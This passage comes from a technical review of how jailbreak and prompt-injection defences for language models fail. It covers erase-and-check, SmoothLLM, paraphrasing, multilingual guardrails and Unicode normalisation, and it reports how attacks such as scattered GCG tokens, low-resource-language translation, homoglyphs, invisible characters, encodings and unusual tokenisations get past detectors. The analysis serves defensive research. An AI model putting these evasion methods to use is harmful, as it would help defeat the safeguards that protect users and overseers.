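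Kumar and colleagues also tested variants that need less computation but lack the proof. One of them, RandEC, checks only a random sample of the deletions. With a 30% sample, it detected more than 90% of GCG prompts, although the sample would include the exact original request only about 30% of the time. The filter must often have recognised a request with a few adversarial tokens still attached, or with a few of its own words missing. So erase-and-check can catch attacks outside its certified set, but without a guarantee.

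GreedyEC makes no assumption about the attack's position. It repeatedly deletes whichever token's removal makes the prompt look most harmful to the filter. In nine rounds, it detected more than 94% of GCG prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and it flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. The tests were static in one respect, because the attacker had optimised the suffixes to fool the classifier but not the deletion procedure around it.

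### Moving the block to the front

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested the assumption that adversarial tokens belong at the end. They ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests and five open chat models of about seven billion parameters, placing the block either before or after the request. Neither position was consistently better. The prefix succeeded more often on Qwen 2.5 (60% compared with 45%), while the suffix succeeded more often on Mistral (94% compared with 71%).

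They then tried each finished string at the start and the end of the prompt, counting a success if either placement worked. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate of strings optimised as prefixes from 83% to 99%. The effect was sometimes larger when a string came from a different model. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time at the end of the prompt, but 73% when the attacker could also try the start.

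Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt at a weakly defended model. Eddoubi and colleagues do not report success rates for the bare requests or for random tokens, so it is hard to tell how much the string itself contributed in its new position. Still, the second attempt takes the attacker little extra effort, since moving a finished string requires no further optimisation.

They did not test any input filters, but erase-and-check's suffix certificate would not cover a prefix. Deleting tokens from the end of the prompt never removes the prefix, so the filter only checks the request with the adversarial block still in front. Insertion mode does cover a prefix, but it needs many more filter runs. A defender who expected blocks only at the two ends could delete from each end in turn, which would take only 41 runs for d = 20, but the attacker could avoid this coverage by placing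 the block one token further in.

Moving the block away from the end of the input can make adversarial tokens much less effective, as it did in the film-review test in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. In the same test, training a classifier to resist disturbances near the end of its input cut the success rate of attacks at the end from 97% to 26%, and of attacks nine-tenths of the way through from 58% to 34%. The success rate of attacks at the start hardly changed, going from 26% to 24%.

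A defence concentrated on the end of the input can therefore help against attacks elsewhere, at least in a classifier that computes its verdict from the final position. This defence changes the model itself, whereas erase-and-check changes only the filter's input, so the result does not directly apply to erase-and-check.

### Scattering the tokens

SlotGCG, the attack by Jeong and colleagues, spreads its adversarial tokens through the request instead of keeping them in one block. It estimates which positions most influence the model's answer from how much attention the model pays to dummy tokens placed there. It then divides the adversarial tokens among those positions and optimises them as GCG does. Kumar and colleagues had not found this kind of infusion attack in 2023.

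Scattering the tokens often made the attack stronger even without a defence. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the success rate rose from 52% to 80%, and the average number of search steps fell from 138 to about 40. On Mistral and Qwen 2.5, the success rate did not change.

The table compares GCG and SlotGCG on 50 AdvBench requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

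| Defence | GCG | SlotGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | 0% | 52% |
| Erase-and-check, reduced infusion variant | 24% | 70% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16% | 16% |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Jeong and colleagues do not name the target model for these tests, but their printed examples come from the same Llama 2 model.

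The suffix certificate's proof still holds after SlotGCG. The theorem covers only a request followed by one block of at most d tokens, and SlotGCG's prompts do not have that form. Deleting up to 20 tokens from the end leaves the earlier adversarial tokens in place and may delete part of the request, so none of the shortened versions need match the original request. GCG's score of zero follows from the theorem if the filter recognises all 50 plain requests. The score jumps to 52% with SlotGCG because the theorem's assumption about attackers fails.

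Suffix mode still seems to have stopped some of the scattered attacks, plausibly because the filter can recognise a request that the deletions have not restored exactly, as it did in the RandEC test.

Infusion mode is the one designed for scattered tokens, yet it let through 24% of ordinary GCG attacks, while suffix mode stopped them all. The difference comes from the settings. Jeong and colleagues deleted at most two tokens at a time and tried only 20 random deletion patterns per prompt. If the attacker had added 20 tokens, whether scattered or in one block, at least 18 would remain in every version, so the filter would never receive the original request without added tokens.

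The test therefore shows how infusion mode performs when a defender reduces it to a practical number of filter runs. The certified procedure would need an erasure limit at least as large as the number of added tokens. For a 15-token request with 20 scattered tokens added, that means about 29 billion filter runs, compared with 21 in suffix mode.

### How to read SlotGCG's success rates

The attack search ran with each defence in place. It stopped early when GPT-4 judged that the model had given a harmful answer, and people then checked the answers by hand. If a defence blocked a weak attempt, the search continued and sometimes found a stronger one. Jeong and colleagues say this is why some attacks did better against a defended model than an undefended one.

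As a result, subtracting a defended success rate from the undefended rate does not measure how much the defence helped. The comparison between GCG and SlotGCG under the same defence is more reliable, because both attacks could keep searching. The 52% is also more worrying, because it applies to an attacker who can keep trying until something gets through.

Jeong and colleagues give 42% as the headline gain under input defences, but no obvious calculation from their results produces exactly that number. The closest match is the average gain over the six defences that filter or alter the input, which is about 41 percentage points across four versions of GCG. Three of those six are variants of SmoothLLM, which randomly alters the prompt. Across all nine defences tested, the average gain is about 29 points. Both averages hide the most informative result, which is that SlotGCG gained between 52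 and 66 points against suffix erase-and-check and nothing against the perplexity filter.

SlotGCG is good evidence against the assumption that an attack is a single block, but by itself it is not much of a threat to commercial models. One set of scattered tokens optimised on Vicuna succeeded on 51% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, but only 1.8% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why the defences reacted differently

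SlotGCG scattered the adversarial tokens through the prompt, but they still read as gibberish, and the harmful request was still there. Suffix erase-and-check depends on the tokens' position, so it no longer protected against the attack. The perplexity filter detects improbable text, and spreading gibberish through a prompt does not make the prompt more predictable. Llama Guard 3 classifies content as harmful or safe, and ordinary GCG and SlotGCG got past it equally often. The other three versions of GCG got past it more often when their tokens were scattered, by two to eight percentage points, or one to four requests out of 50.

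SlotGCG is a stronger attack, which complicates this comparison, but its strength cannot explain the result for suffix mode. If the filter recognises the plain request, no contiguous suffix within the limit can succeed, however strong. The attacker had to use an attack outside the certified set to score above zero.

Readable suffixes like AutoDAN's have the opposite effect, passing a perplexity filter but still falling under the certificate if they have no more than d tokens. Each defence partly covers attacks that the other misses, so a system using both would force an attacker to add text that is readable and also scattered or long. Optimisers might find this difficult, since GCG had trouble satisfying even one extra constraint. The perplexity result offers some support for this, but SlotGCG's objective did not reward readability, so its failure does not show that readable scattered attacks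 are impossible.

GreedyEC might be a more practical defence against scattered tokens than infusion mode, because the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the prompt's length and the number of rounds. Jeong and colleagues did not test it. Its strong results so far are on suffixes, and because it removes the most suspicious token at each step, it could fail when the tokens work only in combination.

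### Requests with nothing to erase

All three modes also rely on the assumption that the prompt still contains the original request, word for word. If an attacker rewrites the request as part of a story, or addresses the model as a character without restrictions, deleting text cannot recover the original.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this with 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They chose fluent prompts whose harmful meaning does not depend on any short run of tokens. With erase-and-check in place, the attack success rate was exactly the same no matter how many tokens the procedure deleted.

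The theory predicts this result. If no deletion reveals a more recognisable request, checking the shortened prompts will usually catch nothing that the filter missed in the full prompt. Pratap and colleagues selected prompts that by definition violate the assumption, so their result is little evidence of how common such attacks are. But they collected the prompts from more than 40 public sources and did not tailor them to any defence, which suggests that an attacker needs no special skill to find one.

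Kumar and colleagues had suggested certificates for altered requests as future work, but their existing method would be hard to extend to them. A defender can list every way of deleting 20 tokens from the end of a prompt but has no comparable list of the ways to reword a request, so no set of operations is sure to undo the change.

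## Attacks assumed to fail when the text is altered (from September 2023)

Erase-and-check tries to recover the original request by deleting what the attacker added. Other defences alter the whole prompt without looking for the adversarial text. They assume that an attack is more fragile than an ordinary request, so the change will stop the attack but the model will still understand the request. GCG gives some reason to expect this, because it chooses each token for its effect in combination with the exact tokens around it.

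### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Jain and colleagues tested two simple defences of this kind in the same September 2023 study as their perplexity filter. In the first, ChatGPT paraphrases each prompt before the protected model receives it. A paraphraser tends to keep meaningful text, so it usually drops a GCG string and keeps the request.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
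|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brought the attack's success rate back to roughly that of the plain request. This did little to protect Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without an attack. Alpaca's rate fell slightly below that of the plain request because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase, and Alpaca then received the refusal as its prompt.

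Paraphrasing lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary instructions by about 10 to 15%. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows the paraphraser can get around it. They found an input that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, output a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

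Their second defence, retokenisation, alters only how the software splits the text into tokens. A tokeniser builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text. If it randomly skips some merges, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". Skipping 40% of merges cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests that had no attack added, 11% compared with 6% before. Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse requests in their usual tokenisation and do so less reliably in another. If so, retokenisation can weaken the model's refusals as well as the attack.

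### How SmoothLLM votes

In October 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, combined random alterations with a vote. Their defence has three steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy and judge whether each answer is harmful.
3. Return one of the answers on the majority side, counting a tie as safe.

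There are three variants. Swap replaces characters scattered through the prompt, insert adds new ones, and patch replaces a single run of neighbouring characters.

The judge can be as simple as a list of stock refusal phrases, which Robey and colleagues used for GCG. This can work because most altered copies of an ordinary question still get an answer, while most altered copies of a fragile attack get a refusal.

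Let a be the chance that one altered copy gets a safe answer. If the copies are independent, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

P(safe) = Σₜ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With nine copies, at least five must be safe. If a = 0.8, this happens 98% of the time. If a = 0.3, it happens about 10% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

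With 21 copies, the chance of a safe vote rises to 99.9% for a = 0.8 and falls below 3% for a = 0.3. Adding copies makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so voting helps only when a typical alteration disables the attack more than half the time.

### The k-unstable assumption

To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds if fewer do. Then a is simply the chance that at least k of them change. Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the swap variant alters M in total. The chance that exactly i of the altered characters fall in the suffix is

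C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives a, apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character. (The formula in the SmoothLLM paper has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i). This must be a slip, since it would make a practically zero for prompts of normal length.)

The result depends heavily on k. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose k is 8. If the defence alters 10% of the prompt, or 16 characters, an average of about nine land in the suffix and a is about 0.8. If it alters 5%, or eight characters, all eight must land in the suffix to reach k, and a is about 0.01. With nine copies, the attack fails 98% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

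This makes the certificate harder to use than the one for erase-and-check. Anyone can see whether a known attack consists of a request and a short suffix, but whether the suffix is k-unstable depends on the model as well as the text. The defender can find out only by altering the attack many times and recording the model's answers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still states the certificate under the same assumption.

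### Results against GCG and the cost to ordinary answers

GCG was fragile in the original tests. Without a defence, it succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. With the defence's swap variant and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of characters swapped, cut the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. A tied vote counts as safe, so an attack on two copies has to survive the alterations to both.

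Some of the headline figures are flattering because Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for N and q and plotted the best combination. They also tested an adaptive attack by optimising GCG strings against a simplified version of SmoothLLM that provides usable gradients. These strings were no stronger than ordinary GCG strings, but that may be as much because the defence is hard to imitate as because it is strong.

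The alterations also lower accuracy on harmless questions. With ten copies and 5% of characters swapped, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 62.1%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it fell from 33.8% to 23.2%. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, although Robey and colleagues describe performance on this test as particularly close to the undefended level. Patch alterations lowered PIQA accuracy less, to 67.0%.

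They propose a fix in which the model answers the unaltered prompt if the vote is safe, and they report that this restored performance on an instruction-following test without weakening the defence. The rule can't be quite right as printed, though, because when every altered copy of a GCG prompt gets a refusal, the vote is safe and the rule would return the harmful answer to the original prompt.

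### Attacks carried by meaning

Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another answers it. With ten copies of each prompt and 5% of characters altered, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. An attack succeeds only if at least six of the ten copies draw a harmful answer, so nearly half the prompts for Vicuna still worked on most of their altered copies. On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM cut the rate from 76% to 12%, but a perplexity filter cut it almost as much, to 15%, which suggests that many of those prompts were not ordinary prose.

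A model can still understand a story with a few wrong letters in it, so an attack that uses the story to get the model to answer still works. A paraphraser can drop a GCG string because the string adds nothing to the meaning of the request, but when the attack is a fictional setting or a character without restrictions, a faithful paraphrase has to include it. A less faithful paraphraser would also distort harmless requests.

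Pratap and colleagues tested several of these defences on their 100 fluent jailbreak prompts. With SmoothLLM, using ten copies and 10% of characters swapped, the average success rate across six models rose slightly, from 13.3% to 15.2%. It was 16.0% with the method from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which takes a vote over paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites that preserve meaning.

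The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Four of the six models refused every prompt even with no defence, so no defence could lower their attack success rate. On Microsoft's Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the surface patterns that trigger a refusal but leaves the meaning intact, much as retokenisation may have done to Vicuna. The increase is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest of 30 comparisons, and one or two results like that would be expected by chance.

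Heavier alteration did help one model. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven reconstructions. It cut the attack success rate on IBM's Granite from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, but the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%. Alteration can therefore weaken attacks carried by meaning, apparently by removing enough of the story. It could also remove details that the model needs from an honest user's prompt.

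### A probabilistic version of the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how attack success changes as more characters are altered. They found no number of changes at which attacks suddenly stopped working. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the success rate after k changes was close to

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This falls from about 30% with no changes to 4% after six, then levels off just above 1%. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

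They therefore replace k-unstable with (k, ε)-unstable, meaning that once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives back the condition that k changes always disable the attack. The chance that one copy is safe now has a lower bound:

a ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k altered characters fall in the suffix)

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants the vote to be safe at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve gives k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters altered, the bound on *a* is about 0.93. They recommend ten copies, although the formula requires only two.

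The new guarantee describes fragility more accurately, but it is narrower. It applies to one kind of attack on one model with one method of alteration, because the curve must be refitted for each combination. The researchers tested two models of seven billion parameters, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

An average over many attacks can also be a poor estimate of ε for any one of them. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one alteration in 20, and voting would then stop nearly all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives every alteration and the rest survive none. Voting would not stop the suffixes that always survive, so 5% of attacks would succeed however many copies the defender used. The formula is valid for a suffix whose ε is known, but a defender facing a new attack has only the average. An attacker can test many suffixes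 and keep the ones that survive.

### SlotGCG and redundancy

Jeong and colleagues also tested SlotGCG against SmoothLLM, again running the search with the defence in place. They used the same 50 requests and a fairly mild setting of six copies, each with 5% of its characters altered.

| SmoothLLM variant | GCG | SlotGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 44% | 86% |
| Insert | 22% | 76% |
| Patch | 24% | 76% |

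Ordinary GCG succeeded far more often here than in the original tests, where its success rates were below 1%. The milder setting probably explains some of the difference, and the continued search some of the rest. Whatever the cause, the original figures do not apply to an attacker who can keep trying against the defended model.

Jeong and colleagues attribute SlotGCG's advantage to redundancy: when an alteration damages some of the scattered tokens, others can compensate. In the certificate's terms, such an attack has a higher k. Scattering the tokens would not be enough to defeat the swap variant, because the calculation of a depends on the number of adversarial characters, not their positions. The failure in erase-and-check was of a different kind, because moving the tokens was enough to take the attack outside the certificate.

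The evidence for redundancy is indirect, since it comes mainly from measuring how evenly the model spreads its attention over the added tokens. SlotGCG is also stronger against undefended models, which could explain part of the gap. A more direct test would be to alter finished strings that the attacker had optimised without SmoothLLM and count how many changes each one survives.

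## Attacks assumed to be in English and ordinary characters (from late 2023)

SmoothLLM and similar defences rely on a model's ability to understand damaged text. That ability also helps attackers, because a model may understand a request written in Zulu or with unusual characters that the detector in front of it does not recognise. Developers could build the assumption that attacks would come in English and ordinary letters into their classifiers through the training data, without deciding to.

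### How a classifier comes to expect English

A classifier trained only on English examples can rely on English words and phrases to recognise attacks. This adds no errors in training, and tests in English will not reveal the problem. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data of several guardrails, which are detectors placed around a model. WildGuard was trained on 86,800 examples, Aegis 2.0 on 30,000 and GuardReasoner on 127,000, all in English.

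The guarded model has usually learned from far more text, in far more languages, than the detector protecting it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, measured the resulting gap with 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts, spread evenly over English and ten other languages, including Tamil, Burmese and Swahili. They compared their own small detector, MLJailDe, with 14 other methods. When trained on English alone, MLJailDe caught 35 of the jailbreaks (10.6%). Thirty of the 330 were in English, so if it caught all of those, it caught only five of the other 300. GPT-5, asked only whether each prompt was safe, flagged 99.7% of the jailbreaks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all of them.

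The 10.6% is partly due to MLJailDe's unusual training method, which pulls examples of the same class closer together. The same underlying language model caught 47.3% after ordinary training on English. Using a large model as the detector closes most of the gap, but running it twice for every message is expensive. Judging by the published precision figures, GPT-5 also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts and Claude about 17%.

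### Translated and mixed-language requests

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the English originals, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Both are low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. An attacker who tried four such languages would have succeeded in at least one of them for 79% of the requests. The attack still depended on GPT-4's ability in the language, and about two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were nonsense or missed the point. Yong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's safety training covered fewer languages than its general abilities did.

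By 2026, models' own refusals were no longer reliably weaker in languages other than English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations in ten languages, many of them the same model with different sampling settings. Twenty-two were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek. Failure to understand the request explained very little of this. GPT models, however, often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found that models gave less harmful content in Korean than in English. When they removed the jailbreak tactics from the prompts, the difference became small for closed models and reversed for open ones.

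All of these results concern the models' answers, but a separate detector can have a language gap even if the model behind it does not. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap by translating prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese, Thai, Lao and Burmese. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each detector caught.

| Detector | Plain requests in English | Plain requests in the other nine languages | Jailbreaks in all ten languages |
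|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 58.78% | 49.63% | 41.02% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74% | 29.40% | 21.91% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The larger Llama Guard fell from 58.78% to 41.02% when several things changed at once. The jailbreaks differ from the plain requests in language, but Shan and colleagues also built them with nine attack techniques and took the underlying requests from other datasets. In the middle column, only the language changes, apart from any translation errors, and the score drops by nine percentage points. OpenAI's moderation tool lost 30 points in the same comparison. Llama Guard also missed 41% of the plain English requests, so it would have been a weak filter on this benchmark even if language had made no difference.

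The smaller Llama Guard seems unaffected by language only because it could barely tell harmful prompts from safe ones. Judging by its precision, it flagged about 46% of safe prompts, close to the share of harmful prompts it flagged.

Attackers can also mix languages. Yang and colleagues tested this using the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. When the words of a request came from several languages, Aegis 2.0's score fell from 86.7 to 45.6, while Llama Guard 3's fell only from 80.7 to 77.1. Llama Guard 3's score fell much further, from 77.1 to 8.7, when the request was placed among harmless passages in low-resource languages. The extra passages may have made the request harder to detect, much as ordinary text lowers the perplexity of a prompt containing gibberish. A test with harmless English passages would be needed to tell how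 much of the drop came from language.

GuardReasoner lost only 2.4 points in the mixed-language test and 6.3 in the other, although its training data was entirely English. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which may help it use its base model's ability in other languages. Aegis 2.0 has a base model from the same family and was also trained only on English, so the training language alone does not determine how well a detector transfers to other languages.

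### Training on more languages

Adding translated examples to the training set can greatly improve detection. When Jiang and colleagues translated their English training prompts into the ten other languages, MLJailDe's detection rate rose from 10.6% to 98.5%, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. They then filtered out poor translations and jailbreaks that no longer worked, which gave their headline result of 97.3% detection with one false alarm among the 330 harmless prompts. The average over five training runs was 96.6%, with about 2% false positives, so the filtering probably helped less than the headline result suggests, and most of the improvement came from adding the translations.

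MLJailDe also worked on languages it had not trained on. Jiang and colleagues left one language at a time out of training and tested the detector on it. It caught at least 28 of the 30 jailbreaks in nine of the languages, and 25 in Burmese. Thirty is a small sample, and all the prompts came from one English collection, so this is better evidence about new languages than about new kinds of attack. Training in several languages does not guarantee broad coverage. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained on English and non-English attacks, caught only 52.7% of the jailbreaks in the same test.

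Shan and colleagues started with a language model that already understood Southeast Asian languages. Without further training, it caught 15% of harmful prompts, so understanding the languages was not enough. After training on 5% of their benchmark, it caught 97% of the harmful prompts in the test portion, with a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. However, all the safe prompts came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from others. The detector could have scored well partly by learning to tell the datasets apart, which would not help with real users.

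Adding attacks in a new language without adding harmless examples may teach the detector to treat the language itself as suspicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a detector trained on both safe and unsafe examples in each of 46 languages to prevent this. Its smaller version had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% across seven benchmarks. An average like that can hide a much higher rate in one language, whose speakers would have ordinary questions blocked more often.

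Guardrails still don't cover every language. Yang and colleagues trained MrGuard on English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and left out low-resource languages for budget reasons. It still did well on several languages it wasn't trained on, with F1 scores from 86.9 to 98.1 across five benchmarks. For African languages, *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that every family of guardrails tested scored highest in English, and warns that English results overstate the protection in other languages. Attackers can also choose from more languages than HaloGuard's 46. In 2023, Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages, at two cents per thousand characters.

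### Translating first, or comparing with English attacks

A defender can instead keep an English detector and translate each prompt into English before screening it. The evidence for this comes mainly from a related task, detecting toxic text. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, cite work by Bell and colleagues in which translating first beat multilingual classifiers, especially in low-resource languages. They caution that translation can change the meaning of a jailbreak. The detector would then judge the mistranslation while the model acts on the original. A language model used as the translator might also answer the prompt instead of translating it, just as ChatGPT sometimes answered prompts that Jain and colleagues asked it to paraphrase.

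Alanova and colleagues avoid translation altogether. They use a multilingual embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language. Their detector compares each prompt x with a fixed "codebook" C of 13,811 English attacks:

s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all c in C

Here f(x) is the prompt's embedding and c is the embedding of one stored attack, both scaled to length one. The product is larger when the two are more alike, and the detector flags x if s(x) reaches a threshold.

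With false positives held to 1%, this caught 91.9% of English attacks on a benchmark of prompt injections that mostly follow standard templates. It caught 78.5% to 87.7% of their translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On a more varied collection of harmful requests, it caught only 3.3% in English and 4.5% to 6.4% of the translations. The failure there has little to do with language, because the method recognises attacks that resemble its examples and most of these requests did not resemble them.

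A larger codebook does not easily fix this. Because s(x) is a maximum, adding examples can raise a harmless prompt's score but never lower it. Alanova and colleagues tested codebooks of different sizes at a looser threshold. For machine-translated Russian prompts, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised detection from 65% to 82% and false positives from 23% to 44%. In English, the full codebook flagged 80% of harmless prompts.

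### Unusual characters

Attackers can also keep the language the same and change the characters. *Data interference* (2025) describes homoglyphs, which look the same or nearly the same but have different code points (the numbers computers use to identify characters). For example, the Latin and Cyrillic letters that look like "a" are homoglyphs. Other characters take up no space on the screen. A person would notice nothing odd, but the detector receives different tokens, often ones that were rare or absent in its training data.

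In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues tried 12 kinds of character change on six detectors. Five of the detectors screen for prompt injections, and the table shows how many injections they missed.

| Detector | Missed before the changes | Missed after the changes (average of 12 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% |
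| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.9% | 20.3% |

The first column shows that two of the detectors were already missing many attacks before the changes. For Protect AI's first version, the changes raised the miss rate by only about 16 percentage points. (The first column seems to come from a slightly larger set of prompts, so the differences are approximate.) Prompt Guard, the predecessor of the Meta classifier that Jiang and colleagues tested, went from missing almost nothing to missing most injections. It missed only 2.8% when Hackett and colleagues instead changed individual words, mostly to near-synonyms or misspellings, so its weakness was specifically in how it handled characters.

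The sixth detector, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, screens only for jailbreaks. It missed 13% of them before the changes and 73% afterwards.

One way of hiding text in characters that display nothing evaded every detector every time, while randomly deleting letters evaded them 27% of the time for injections and 8% for jailbreaks. The two versions of Protect AI's detector use the same underlying language model, so the second version's better results probably come from its training, though it was still vulnerable to hidden text.

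These rates measure how often altered text evades the detector, but an attack succeeds only if the model also understands the text. Hackett and colleagues partly checked this but say it needs more rigorous measurement. An unusual encoding can fail because the model doesn't understand it. In the 2023 tests on GPT-4, Yong and colleagues also tried requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and only 0.19% succeeded. They suggest that OpenAI may already have protected the model against such requests.

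### Normalising and decoding text

Normalisation converts variant characters to a standard form before the detector reads them. Unicode, the standard that assigns code points, defines several procedures for this. They can turn extra-wide letters into ordinary ones, but they leave Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes alone because these are different letters. Defenders therefore add a table of substitutions and delete invisible characters.

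Some of the most detailed measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which face the same tricks. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a table of 47 look-alike pairs for reversing character substitutions. When look-alikes were the only change, the table restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its level on unaltered text. Deleting invisible characters restored 97% of documents exactly. Unicode's full list of look-alikes reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the small table, but it performed worse overall. On one dataset it rewrote 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the small table, and it increased false accusations against human writers for four of nine detectors, while the small table increased them for none.

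Normalisation can also bring back the assumption that text is in English. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones restores disguised English words, but it also corrupts genuine Russian text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which also concerns AI-written text, describes a procedure that removes accents and all invisible formatting characters. This would damage text in Hindi, where many vowels are written with similar marks, and in Persian, where some words contain an invisible character. A defender who expects text in several languages could apply the substitutions only to words that mix alphabets, though this would miss a word written entirely in look-alikes.

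*DeBERTa-ConPara* also reports that normalising incoming text helps but normalising the training data does not, because it removes the altered examples a detector could learn from. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the original and the normalised text and raising an alert when normalisation removes invisible or control characters. This preserves evidence of tampering, although ordinary Persian text would trigger some of the same alerts.

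Text in an encoding such as Base64 contains only ordinary characters, so it has to be decoded. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that one input scanner for AI payment agents caught look-alike characters, invisible characters and attacks in six languages other than English, but missed instructions in Base64 or in the encoding used for web addresses. The proposed fix is to decode the text before scanning it. An attacker can put one encoding inside another, so the scanner would have to keep decoding until nothing changed and check the text at every stage.

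### One text, many tokenisations

Jain and colleagues tried retokenisation as a defence, but it can also serve as an attack. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *Adversarial Tokenization* that the number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length, while models train almost entirely on the standard split.

Geh and colleagues found that models still understand text split into tokens in unusual ways, though less well as the splits move further from the standard. Refusals also weaken, apparently because safety training uses much less data than the training that teaches a model language. This supports Jain and colleagues' suspicion about why random retokenisation made Vicuna answer more harmful requests. An attacker can search for a split that is unusual enough to avoid a refusal but close enough to the standard for the model to understand.

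Token splits optimised against chat models also helped harmful requests get past safety classifiers with matching tokenisers. On AdvBench, Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 3.3% with standard tokens to 16.2% with the optimised splits, and on a smaller set of harmful questions it rose from 33.3% to 55.6%. Google's ShieldGemma already missed 53.3% of AdvBench requests with standard tokens, and missed 63.3% with the splits. A search run against the classifiers themselves might find splits that evade them more often.

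This assumption is easier to enforce than the others. The attack requires sending tokens directly, and most chat services accept only text, which they tokenise themselves. A service that does accept tokens can convert them to text and tokenise it again. Geh and colleagues say that this solves the problem completely only if no two tokens stand for the same string. Gemma 2 has 8,381 pairs that do and Llama 3 has 309,862, so the conversion can lose information that an honest user meant to send. Accepting only text also blocks the attack, but removes token-level access that some developers need. Neither measure protects an openly released model, because whoever runs it controls the tokeniser.

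## Injections assumed to look hostile or to give orders (from 2024)

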